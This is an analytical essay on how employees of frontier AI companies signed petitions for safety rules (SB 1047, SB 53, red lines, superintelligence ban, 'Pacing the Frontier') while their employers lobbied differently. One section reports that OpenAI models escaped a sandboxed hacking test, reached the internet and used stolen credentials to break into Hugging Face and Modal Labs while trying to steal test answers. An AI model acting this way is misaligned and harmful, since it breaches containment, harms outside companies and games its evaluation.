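OpenAI's staff had a financial reason to keep any disagreement to themselves. The company asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Former employees Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) wrote in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* that millions of dollars were at stake.

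Former OpenAI researchers rarely criticized the company, but readers abroad could not tell which of them were content and which were bound by contract not to criticize it. Their silence was therefore almost useless as evidence. Criticism from someone who had refused the contract was much more useful, and Kokotajlo had refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth as a result.

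The news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. OpenAI then said it would not take back anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from the promise. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* attributes this retreat to the public outcry.

In June 2024 thirteen people, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees and two with ties to Google DeepMind, published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". They asked AI companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risks, to give staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board and to regulators, and to protect employees who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law mostly covers reports of illegal conduct, and that many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal.

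All four current OpenAI employees on the letter withheld their names. An anonymous signature is usually weak evidence, because the signer puts no reputation behind it and outsiders can't judge how well placed the signer is. But here the anonymity itself suggests that the four still expected to suffer for signing, even though OpenAI had given up its claim on people's equity about two weeks earlier.

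Two weeks after the letter appeared, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) quoted it at the start of its analysis of SB 1047.

### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, so it spared small developers. It covered any company that did business in California, wherever it was based.

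A developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol before training such a model and keep the ability to shut it down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harms", such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage, and take reasonable care to prevent them. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules, and the bill would have protected employees who reported dangers to the state.

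Wiener softened the bill in August 2024, partly in response to Anthropic. The company had asked him to remove most penalties where no harm had occurred or was imminent, drop a planned state agency called the Frontier Model Division, and delete references to perjury, according to *AI Safety Newsletter #40* from the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors. Both houses passed the amended version by large majorities at the end of the month.

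### The companies' positions on SB 1047

In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models. It said that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle. It also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. A federal framework, it said, would help the United States keep its advantage over "countries like China".

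Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was mostly accurate, since OpenAI objected to state agencies enforcing the rules but not to the protocols, the audits or the whistleblower protections. No amendment in Sacramento could have met the company's main objection.

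Whether OpenAI would accept binding rules therefore depended on what it wanted from Washington. It listed three bills in Congress that it supported, which would have established the US AI Safety Institute in law, expanded access to computing for research and funded AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have required developers to test anything. It also cited the Bletchley Declaration and two other international agreements as progress under way, but none of these is binding.

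Saunders and Kokotajlo answered their former employer the next day. They wrote that most of what SB 1047 required was already in the voluntary promises OpenAI had made to the White House and at the Seoul summit. The bill would have made those promises enforceable. They took OpenAI's resistance as a reason to doubt the promises, and a foreign government could reasonably do the same. A more charitable explanation is that OpenAI may have been willing to keep its promises but did not want each state to define them differently.

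The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reports that Google told legislators the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Meta objected mainly on behalf of open models, which anyone can download and modify. In a five-page letter to Wiener, the Meta executive Rob Sherman complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta's difficulty was practical as well as commercial, because a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

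Anthropic came closest to supporting the bill. On the same day as OpenAI's letter, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company was not certain of this. News reports described this simply as support. Anthropic (2024) took nearly the opposite view from OpenAI on who should regulate AI. It agreed that the federal government might in theory be the better regulator, but it expected serious misuse of AI to become possible within one to three years and feared that Congress would not act in time.

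Anthropic also listed its remaining objections to SB 1047, including "overly expansive whistleblower protections that are subject to abuse". Anthropic was the developer most favourable to the bill, yet it objected to the part that most helped its own staff. OpenAI opposed the whole bill but did not mention the whistleblower protections.

### The employees' letter and the veto

On 9 September, with the bill on Newsom's desk, current and former employees of the frontier companies published a letter supporting it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) counted around 120 signers, while Tech.co counted 113. The signers wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", and that companies could feasibly test for these risks and adopt reasonable safeguards.

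Tech.co cites the San Francisco Standard's finding that 37 of the signers worked at companies that opposed the bill. The others included former employees, as well as Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah and xAI's head of legal, neither of whom was contradicting their employer. xAI's chief executive, Elon Musk, also backed the bill. The table compares the 37 with the number of employees at the same companies who had signed the extinction statement, excluding chief executives.

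| Employer | Extinction statement | SB 1047 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 63 | 19 |
| OpenAI | 28 | 15 |
| Meta | 2 | 3 |

At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, far more people signed a statement that their chief executive had also signed than one that contradicted the company. The numbers hardly changed at Meta, the only one of the three companies whose chief executive had not signed in 2023. One would expect this if some of the support in 2023 came from people who were content to agree with their chief executive.

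There are other explanations. The extinction statement stayed open for signatures for well over a year, several of OpenAI's safety researchers had left by September 2024, and a person can fear extinction from AI and still think SB 1047 is a bad bill.

The 37 signatures are still better evidence of conviction than those of 2023. OpenAI's opposition had been public for almost three weeks, so its employees knew they were contradicting their employer, and they were supporting a specific bill with penalties. For a foreign government, the letter is good evidence that some well-placed researchers wanted binding rules. It doesn't show whether they would have wanted the same limits in a treaty with China, since SB 1047 was a state law and the signers did not raise the subject.

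Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, as OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted. But in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) did not adopt OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them. Smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, so the lobbying may have influenced him more than he admitted.

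### How race framing entered the lobbying

Perrigo's account of OpenAI's requests in Brussels does not mention China, but by August 2024 the company was citing competition with China to oppose a state safety bill. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces that argument to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. According to a New Yorker report it cites, Altman told US intelligence officials that year that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project." He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up, and one official concluded that he was making a sales pitch.

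In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Defence contractors cited competition with China to ask for larger military budgets. The Biden administration cited it as a reason to keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands, and imposed broad export controls in October 2022.

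In the fight over SB 1047, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements in 2025 about the race with China. The group's chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China an opening. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched the super PAC Leading the Future, which also used the race with China as a theme.

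Anthropic shared the premise but drew a different conclusion. Amodei argued that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first, and he wanted tighter controls on chip exports. The chipmaker Nvidia claimed that America would win by selling its technology to the world. Since the same argument can support either more or less export regulation, a foreign reader can learn little from it about what a company believes about safety, but can learn what the company thinks will persuade Washington.

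Transformer's main funder is a foundation with close links to Anthropic, which might make readers suspicious of its criticism of OpenAI and Meta. But it also criticizes Amodei, naming him as a key figure in spreading the idea of a race.

### The submissions to the AI Action Plan

Early in 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on a national AI Action Plan. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all replied that March, which makes their submissions useful for comparison.

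The companies divided most sharply over preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws and offered a voluntary partnership with the federal government in return. It had argued in 2024 that regulation should be federal, but it did not ask the federal government for mandatory testing. This is stronger evidence about its position than the letter to Wiener, because a preference for one level of government can no longer explain it. Google also wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Anthropic did not ask for preemption, and in June Amodei publicly opposed a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years.

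Anthropic wanted stricter export controls that covered more kinds of chip and lowered the quantity allowed without a licence. Google complained that the existing controls put too heavy a burden on American cloud companies. OpenAI wanted to persuade more countries to use American AI while keeping China shut out.

Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission and found that the company invoked China in support of every proposal, from faster construction of data centres to looser copyright rules on training data. OpenAI described the aim as ensuring that "American-led AI built on democratic principles" prevailed over the autocratic AI of the Chinese Communist Party. A Chinese official who had read only the extinction statement would have found it hard to reconcile with OpenAI's submission.

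The White House published its plan in July. Its opening line says the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and the plan discourages states from regulating. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan appeared. A Chinese participant there said the opening line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one second-hand remark, but it describes a difficulty for the Chinese scientists whom Western signers most need as partners.

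### SB 53

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Wiener also wrote. After the veto, Newsom had asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier AI. The group included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. They recommended more transparency, and in a statement published by the California Governor's Office (2025), they praised the new law for moving towards the "trust but verify" principles in their report.

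SB 53 asks less of developers than SB 1047 did. Developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, as Fortune (2025) explains, but no outside auditor has to check the plans. They must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The law also protects employees from retaliation if they report certain risks or breaches of the law.

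Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company and the staff who had spoken out were largely on the same side, so the staff's warnings were not dissent from Anthropic on this point. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so the law required little new of it and mostly obliged its competitors to do what it was already doing. That gave Anthropic a commercial reason to support the bill, but a company that sincerely wanted the whole industry to behave better would also have supported it.

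The law met part of what the "Right to Warn" signers had asked for. An employee who tells the authorities about a catastrophic risk now has legal protection in California. The whistleblower provisions do not cover signing a petition, which reports no particular danger, so they did little to change the risk for later signers.

### Anthropic's testimony to the Senate

On 2 December 2025, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified on the company's behalf before a subcommittee of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, and Transformer, citing WIRED, names him among those behind the 2022 chip controls.

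Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, urged the United States and its allies to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in AI. He argued that access to advanced chips and the machines that make them was the most important factor within American control. He said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best domestic chips, and that manufacturers made perhaps a hundred times as many of them. He asked Congress to prevent China from getting chips close to the leading generation, to tighten allied controls on manufacturing equipment, and to consider restricting Chinese companies' remote access to American models.

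Chhabra did raise safety, noting that leading Chinese laboratories do not usually publish tests for misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that departs from what its developers intend. He proposed voluntary common standards for testing models before release, limited to the United States and like-minded partners. He expected these standards to lead allied countries to prefer American models. He proposed no agreement with China, and told senators that the Chinese Communist Party "does not seek complementarity or coexistence".

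Five months earlier, Sam Bowman of Anthropic had signed the Shanghai statement, whose signers wanted an international body to coordinate red lines that outsiders could verify. Chhabra did not oppose such a body, and someone could sincerely hold both views. But his call for the widest possible lead gave Beijing little reason to think that Anthropic wanted mutual restraint.

Anthropic had also given up revenue for its position. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that were majority-owned by firms based in China, and Chhabra said it had put national security ahead of near-term profit. In signaling theory, lost revenue is much better evidence of a company's intentions than testimony. An official in Beijing therefore has good reason to believe that Anthropic means what it says about Chinese power, and to give more weight to Chhabra's requests than to Bowman's signature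 when judging the company.

### Requests and contradictions by company

The last column of the table distinguishes between opposing a measure, asking for policies that make it harder to achieve, and funding a campaign against it.

| Company | What it asked for | Staff statement concerned | Relation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No default "high risk" label for general-purpose AI in the EU (2022) | Extinction statement | No contradiction, since the statement proposed no rules |
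| OpenAI | Rejection of SB 1047 (2024) | SB 1047 letter, 15 current employees | Opposes the measure |
| OpenAI | Relief from state laws, with voluntary federal testing (2025) | SB 1047 letter | Makes a similar state law harder to achieve |
| Google | Rejection of SB 1047 (2024), then preemption (2025) | SB 1047 letter, 19 current Google DeepMind employees | Opposes the measure, then makes a similar one harder to achieve |
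| Meta | Rejection of SB 1047 (2024) | SB 1047 letter, 3 current employees | Opposes the measure, and later funds a group that campaigns against state laws |
| Anthropic | Amendments to SB 1047, then qualified approval (2024) | SB 1047 letter, including a co-founder | Mostly agrees, but objects to the scope of the whistleblower protections |
| Anthropic | Passage of SB 53 (2025) | "Right to Warn" | Agrees on protection for staff who report risks |
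| Anthropic | Tighter export controls and the largest possible lead over China (2025) | Venice and Shanghai statements, one current employee | Makes the measure harder to achieve without opposing it |
| xAI | Passage of SB 1047, through its chief executive (2024) | SB 1047 letter, including its head of legal | Agrees |

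## Autumn 2025: individual signatures on red lines and superintelligence

In September 2025, while SB 53 awaited Newsom's signature, campaigners brought a petition for binding limits on AI to the United Nations. A second petition followed in October. Employees of the frontier AI companies signed both, but none of the three chief executives who had signed the 2023 extinction statement signed either one.

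### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly in New York on 22 September. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage the campaign. More than 200 prominent people had signed by then, including ten Nobel laureates, according to *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN*, an AFP report in The Star.

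The signers want governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Some of the organizers' examples of red lines would restrict uses of AI, such as mass surveillance or giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons. Others would bar developers from building systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorization, or that people cannot switch off after losing control of them.

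The call does not commit its signers to any of these examples, because the organizers leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. Someone who wants a treaty on nuclear command could sign and still oppose a limit on self-improving AI, which would affect the companies far more.

Signers did accept the principle of enforcement. The organizers suggest a treaty, national regulators with the power to license advanced systems, and an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to check that companies comply. They also want the agreement to build on promises developers have already made. At the Seoul summit in 2024, leading companies pledged to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. OpenAI's safety framework calls for halting development if a model reaches a critical level of hacking ability before adequate safeguards exist. A company that meant these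 promises would lose little under similar red lines beyond the option to abandon them later.

### Company staff on the red lines list

The best-known company employees to sign at the launch were Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI; Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer; and Ian Goodfellow, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind who invented an influential method of generating images. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is also listed among the prominent signatories, but the organizers do not date the signatures, so he may have added his name later.

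*Individual Signatories*, from Global Call for AI Red Lines, gives the job titles of less famous signers. The initial signatories include at least four more people from OpenAI, eight from Anthropic, 16 from Google DeepMind and ten from other parts of Google. No current Meta employee is among them. Many of these people work on safety. For instance, Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, and Dan Mossing leads OpenAI's work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output. The list also includes several software engineers, a product manager and a cyber forensics consultant.

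Safety researchers are well placed to judge the danger, but many chose the work because they were already worried, and would probably have signed regardless of what they had seen inside the company. Their signatures are therefore less informative about the danger than their job titles suggest. Engineers with no professional interest in safety are less qualified to judge the danger, but their signatures were harder to predict.

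Zaremba, a founder of OpenAI, has more influence there than an ordinary researcher, but Altman, who can speak for the company, did not sign. Zaremba's signature did not clearly contradict OpenAI's lobbying. The company had argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI, and the federal government would have to negotiate any treaty. But OpenAI had asked Washington for voluntary testing, and the call was for enforceable limits. Scott Wiener, who wrote the California bill that OpenAI had opposed a year earlier, signed too. A foreign ministry could reasonably conclude that enforceable limits had a supporter near the top of OpenAI, but not that the company would accept them.

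The Chinese developer z.AI endorsed the call as an organization, and its founder, Tang Jie, signed as an individual. No American frontier company is listed among the organizations that endorsed it. Other Chinese signers include Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng, who had all taken part in earlier international efforts on AI safety. Huang Tiejun also signed, and his organization, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, endorsed the call.

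### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October the Future of Life Institute released the superintelligence statement that Leo Gao of OpenAI signed. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead.

The statement leaves open who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, and how anyone would measure public support. A poll the institute published at the same time gives some idea of how far off that support was. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, reports that 64 percent of American adults thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was provably safe and controllable. Only 5 percent supported the existing, largely unregulated development of advanced AI.

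Nolan's article, published on the morning of the launch, reported more than 1,000 signatures. The Future of Life Institute announced over 15,000 later that day and almost 65,000 in the newsletter that followed, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. By mid-2026 it had counted 134,015.

Almost all of that growth came from the general public. In November, the Future of Life Institute counted only 15 current employees of the American frontier companies among the signatories. The newsletter had also mentioned researchers from Meta, but the institute counted none, so the newsletter may have included former employees. The institute also found nobody from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, so z.AI's competitors may well disagree with its chief executive.

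The Daily Beast reports that the organizers quoted past warnings about superintelligence by Altman and Elon Musk to support the statement. Altman had not signed it, but a hurried reader abroad could easily have taken him for a supporter of the ban.

### What changed after 2023

The table compares the two texts with the extinction statement. The figures for the red lines call are minimums and leave out Pachocki.

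| | Extinction statement (May 2023) | Red lines call (September 2025) | Superintelligence statement (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Make extinction risk a global priority | International agreement with enforcement | Prohibition until two conditions hold |
| What governments would forbid | Nothing specific | For negotiators to decide | Development of superintelligence |
| Deadline | None | End of 2026 | None |
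| Chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | All three | None | None |
| Other OpenAI staff | 28 | 5 | 4 |
| Other Anthropic staff | 14 | 9 | 6 |
| Other Google DeepMind staff | 63 | 17 | 5 |

The chief executives stopped signing as the requests became more specific. The red lines call sets a deadline and demands enforcement but leaves open what would be prohibited. The superintelligence statement names what it would prohibit but sets no deadline and doesn't say who would enforce the prohibition. Either would allow someone outside a company to stop it from building or selling something, whereas a chief executive could sign the extinction statement without giving up any control.

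The decline in other signatures is harder to interpret. The 2023 figures come from a list that had been open for well over a year. The organizers of the red lines call reviewed each submission and wanted people "of significant standing or achievement". But the companies grew between 2023 and 2025, so the share of their staff who signed fell more than the number of signatures did.

Recruitment probably accounts for some of the differences between companies. In its acknowledgements, the Global Call for AI Red Lines thanks Fabien Roger of Anthropic, and Goodfellow and Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind, for helping to find other signers. It mentions nobody at OpenAI who did this. Google DeepMind's 17 signatures may therefore owe more to recruiting by two employees than to greater alarm at the company, and the drop to five a month later may only mean that nobody recruited colleagues again.

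A lack of invitations is a poor explanation for why the chief executives didn't sign, at least in October. Anyone could sign the superintelligence statement online, and the organizers would surely have welcomed Altman or Hassabis. In its launch release, the Future of Life Institute instead highlighted people from outside the industry, including a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two evangelical leaders.

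Fear of the employer may have kept some staff from signing. The organizers of the red lines call thanked its early signers for being "courageous enough to speak truthfully about their beliefs", which suggests the organizers thought signing was risky. The number of OpenAI signers fell only from five in September to four in October, even though a ban on superintelligence conflicts much more directly with the company's plans than unspecified red lines do. If fear were the main obstacle, the drop would probably have been sharper. Gao signed both texts and was still at OpenAI in 2026, when Gao signed again. These numbers are tiny, and they don't show how many people wanted to sign but decided against it.

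Some employees disagreed. In an online discussion of Gao's views, another OpenAI employee opposed a ban or pause on AI in general, partly because it would deprive people of the benefits. They also expected computing power to accumulate during a ban, which could make progress more abrupt afterward. But they would have supported a ban in advance on dangerous superintelligence. Someone with those views might sign the October statement or refuse, depending on how broadly they thought a government would apply it.

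Critics outside the companies raised a related objection. Dean Ball, an American policy writer, argued that a working prohibition would need a global organization with almost unchecked power, which might be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people had rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined the terms. Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to put into practice. A researcher persuaded by Ball could be just as frightened as Gao and still decline to sign.

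Disagreement is also the most natural explanation for why the chief executives did not sign the October statement. Nolan names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies trying to build superintelligence, so by signing, their leaders would have been asking governments to ban their own main project. Their absence from the red lines call is harder to explain, since the same companies had accepted the idea of intolerable risks at Seoul. Their leaders may have objected to enforcement, and may also have preferred not to endorse international regulation while asking for favours from an administration that opposed it.

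### The US government's response

That same week, Yoshua Bengio presented the red lines call to the UN Security Council. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told the Council that the United States would "totally reject" any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally or govern it worldwide, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The next day the General Assembly opened its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states to discuss the subject.

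Kratsios also rejected the reason for such limits, calling existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. He wanted other countries to build their own AI systems on secure American infrastructure. The administration's AI Action Plan already aimed to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Axios (2025) concluded that the United States might stay out of any global agreement on handling AI disasters.

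For a foreign ministry, Washington's opposition was much better evidence about the prospects of an agreement than anything on the list of signatories. It also makes the companies' tolerance of the signatures less informative, because a company could let its staff ask for a treaty knowing they were unlikely to get one. But a chief executive who signed would have publicly contradicted the White House.

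Kratsios repeated this position at the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and said "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The administration objects to control by international bodies, so a direct agreement with Beijing remains possible. The organizers of the red lines call note that Trump and Xi Jinping discussed guardrails on AI at their summit in 2026.

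### Company silence and coverage abroad

The companies seem to have said very little about either text. AFP's report on the red lines call and Nolan's on the superintelligence statement include no comment from any of them. OpenAI's closest thing to a response came more than a year later, when it called for limits on superintelligence while insisting on building smarter AI. The companies may have stayed silent in 2025 out of tolerance, indifference or a wish to avoid giving the petitions more publicity.

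AFP reported in The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, that the signers included "scientists working at AI giants Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI". It named none of them and did not mention that the companies' chief executives had not signed. *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates*, from the regulatory news service MLex, described them as "senior staff and founders of major AI developers". That is accurate for Zaremba but makes the list sound more representative of the industry than it was, and "industry leaders" in the headline does so even more.

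*Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026*, from the international digital policy project CADE, named Zaremba as a co-founder of OpenAI and listed Goodfellow among the prominent researchers. *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, from the American site eWeek, was less careful about affiliations, saying that the signers "have worked or are currently working" for companies including Baidu and xAI. Ya-Qin Zhang had left Baidu, and Dan Hendrycks is an adviser to xAI.

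October's coverage focused more on celebrities and politicians. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* highlighted Steve Wozniak, Richard Branson and Meghan Markle, and mentioned that Meta was hiring researchers to speed up its work on superintelligence.

These reports mostly name the signers' employers to show that the signers know the subject. None of them accuses the companies of a strategy or presents the signers as rebels against their employers. A reader who relied on them could easily come to think that the companies supported the statements, because the reports omit that the chief executives did not sign and that the companies were lobbying the other way.

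### The end-2026 deadline

As of early December 2026, less than a month before the deadline, governments have not agreed on international red lines. The organizers had always had a more modest fallback goal, which was that by the end of 2026 either the General Assembly would begin work on a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing states would issue a ministerial statement to launch them.

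The campaign made some progress on what the red lines might cover. In its first six months it held six workshops in five countries, with diplomats, independent experts and researchers from frontier companies. According to the organizers, the same six concerns came up each time: loss of control, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. That is encouraging, although people who attend these workshops are likely to support red lines already.

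Political support grew in September 2026. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked for agreed red lines and complained that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI. Two weeks later, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

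The organizers welcomed the leaders' call and counted more than 27 heads of state and government who had signed it within two days. But their *Statement on RSI 2026* (CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, 2026) still had to urge governments to open negotiations. It also made the organizers' request more specific, asking for limits on recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself) until developers can do it safely.

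Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Even if governments meet his timetable, they will be almost eleven months later than the company employees and others who signed the red lines call had asked.

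## February to August 2026: mass staff petitions and company endorsements

The red lines call and the superintelligence statement were requests to governments, so a company could let its staff sign them without changing its own conduct. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI made a demand of their own managers. In July, more than a thousand employees of the leading companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a request to the US government. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request.

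### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In early 2026, the Pentagon pressed AI companies to loosen restrictions on its use of their models. Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk". Google and OpenAI employees then urged their leaders to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing both uses, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. They thought the Pentagon was trying to make each company afraid that the others would give in.

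Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 signers on 27 February. Engadget soon counted over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. About half of these signers withheld their names. The total eventually approached 900. The organizers said they had no ties to any AI company.

At first the OpenAI signers seemed to agree with their employer, because Sam Altman told staff in a memo that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, "seemingly agreeing to terms Anthropic had rejected". In March, Google and OpenAI employees acting in a personal capacity signed a court filing supporting Anthropic.

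The filing is good evidence that the employees were dissenting, because someone who helps a competitor in court is unlikely to be carrying out their employer's plan. It partly agreed with Altman, who had also criticized the Pentagon's threats. The letter was about military use, so a foreign ministry can learn nothing from it about international limits. It does show that hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI were willing to pressure their managers, though many only anonymously.

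### The request in "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* told the US government that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, with AI systems doing much of the work of building their successors. It warned of a real risk that capabilities would then advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Because competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, it asked the government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that pacing would need.

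The signers wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, but did not ask anyone to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause". The text they signed does not specify the threshold at which pacing should begin, which countries should take part, who would control the tools, or whether any company would have to obey.

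It also doesn't describe the tools. Some would have to let countries check on each other, since a government that slowed down would want proof that its rivals had done the same. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi Mowshowitz cites research in which MIRI found that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if the operator reports enough information. In principle, an inspector could rerun a sample of a data centre's work to check whether the operator had described it truthfully.

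A company that supported the request in July 2026 could go on training and selling models exactly as before, whereas the red lines call would have exposed it to enforceable prohibitions by the end of the year. But the signers did concede that society "may need the option to buy time", which companies that describe AI development as a race usually avoid saying. They also asked for an international effort from an administration that had rejected international control of AI at the UN.

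### The breach at Hugging Face

A week before the petition appeared, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed environment where it was testing their hacking skills. The models were the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased research system. They found a previously unknown vulnerability that gave them access to the internet. Trying to steal the answers to the test, they then used stolen credentials and other weaknesses to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

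Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself and reported it to law enforcement, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* adds that the models broke into a second company, Modal Labs. Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

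Some signers were thinking about the breach. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called it "a clear and undeniable warning sign". But the organizers probably began work before OpenAI disclosed it, because a week is very little time to agree on a text across rival companies and collect more than a thousand names. The breach may have brought in more signers without being the reason for the petition.

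For a foreign government that wants to know whether the danger is real, the breach is better evidence than the signatures because it had a victim outside OpenAI and was against OpenAI's interests.

### Counting the signers

The list had 1,134 names on 28 July and 1,224 the next day. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives a total of 1,324 on 2 August. A copy of the list from 28 July includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The remaining 18 came from smaller developers and companies such as Microsoft and Amazon.

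On the evening of 28 July, the AI researcher Andrew Trask estimated the share of each company's staff who had signed, and Mowshowitz published the figures.

| Employer | Signers | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These figures are unofficial and rough. Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn, where people write their own profiles. Some employees have no profile, and some former employees never update theirs. He counted signers by searching the petition's web page for each company's name, which also counted mentions in comments and repeats within an entry. Several Google signers, for example, gave titles such as "Research Engineer, Google DeepMind", followed by "Google" as the employer. This probably didn't inflate the totals much, since they are close to those in the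 copy of the list.

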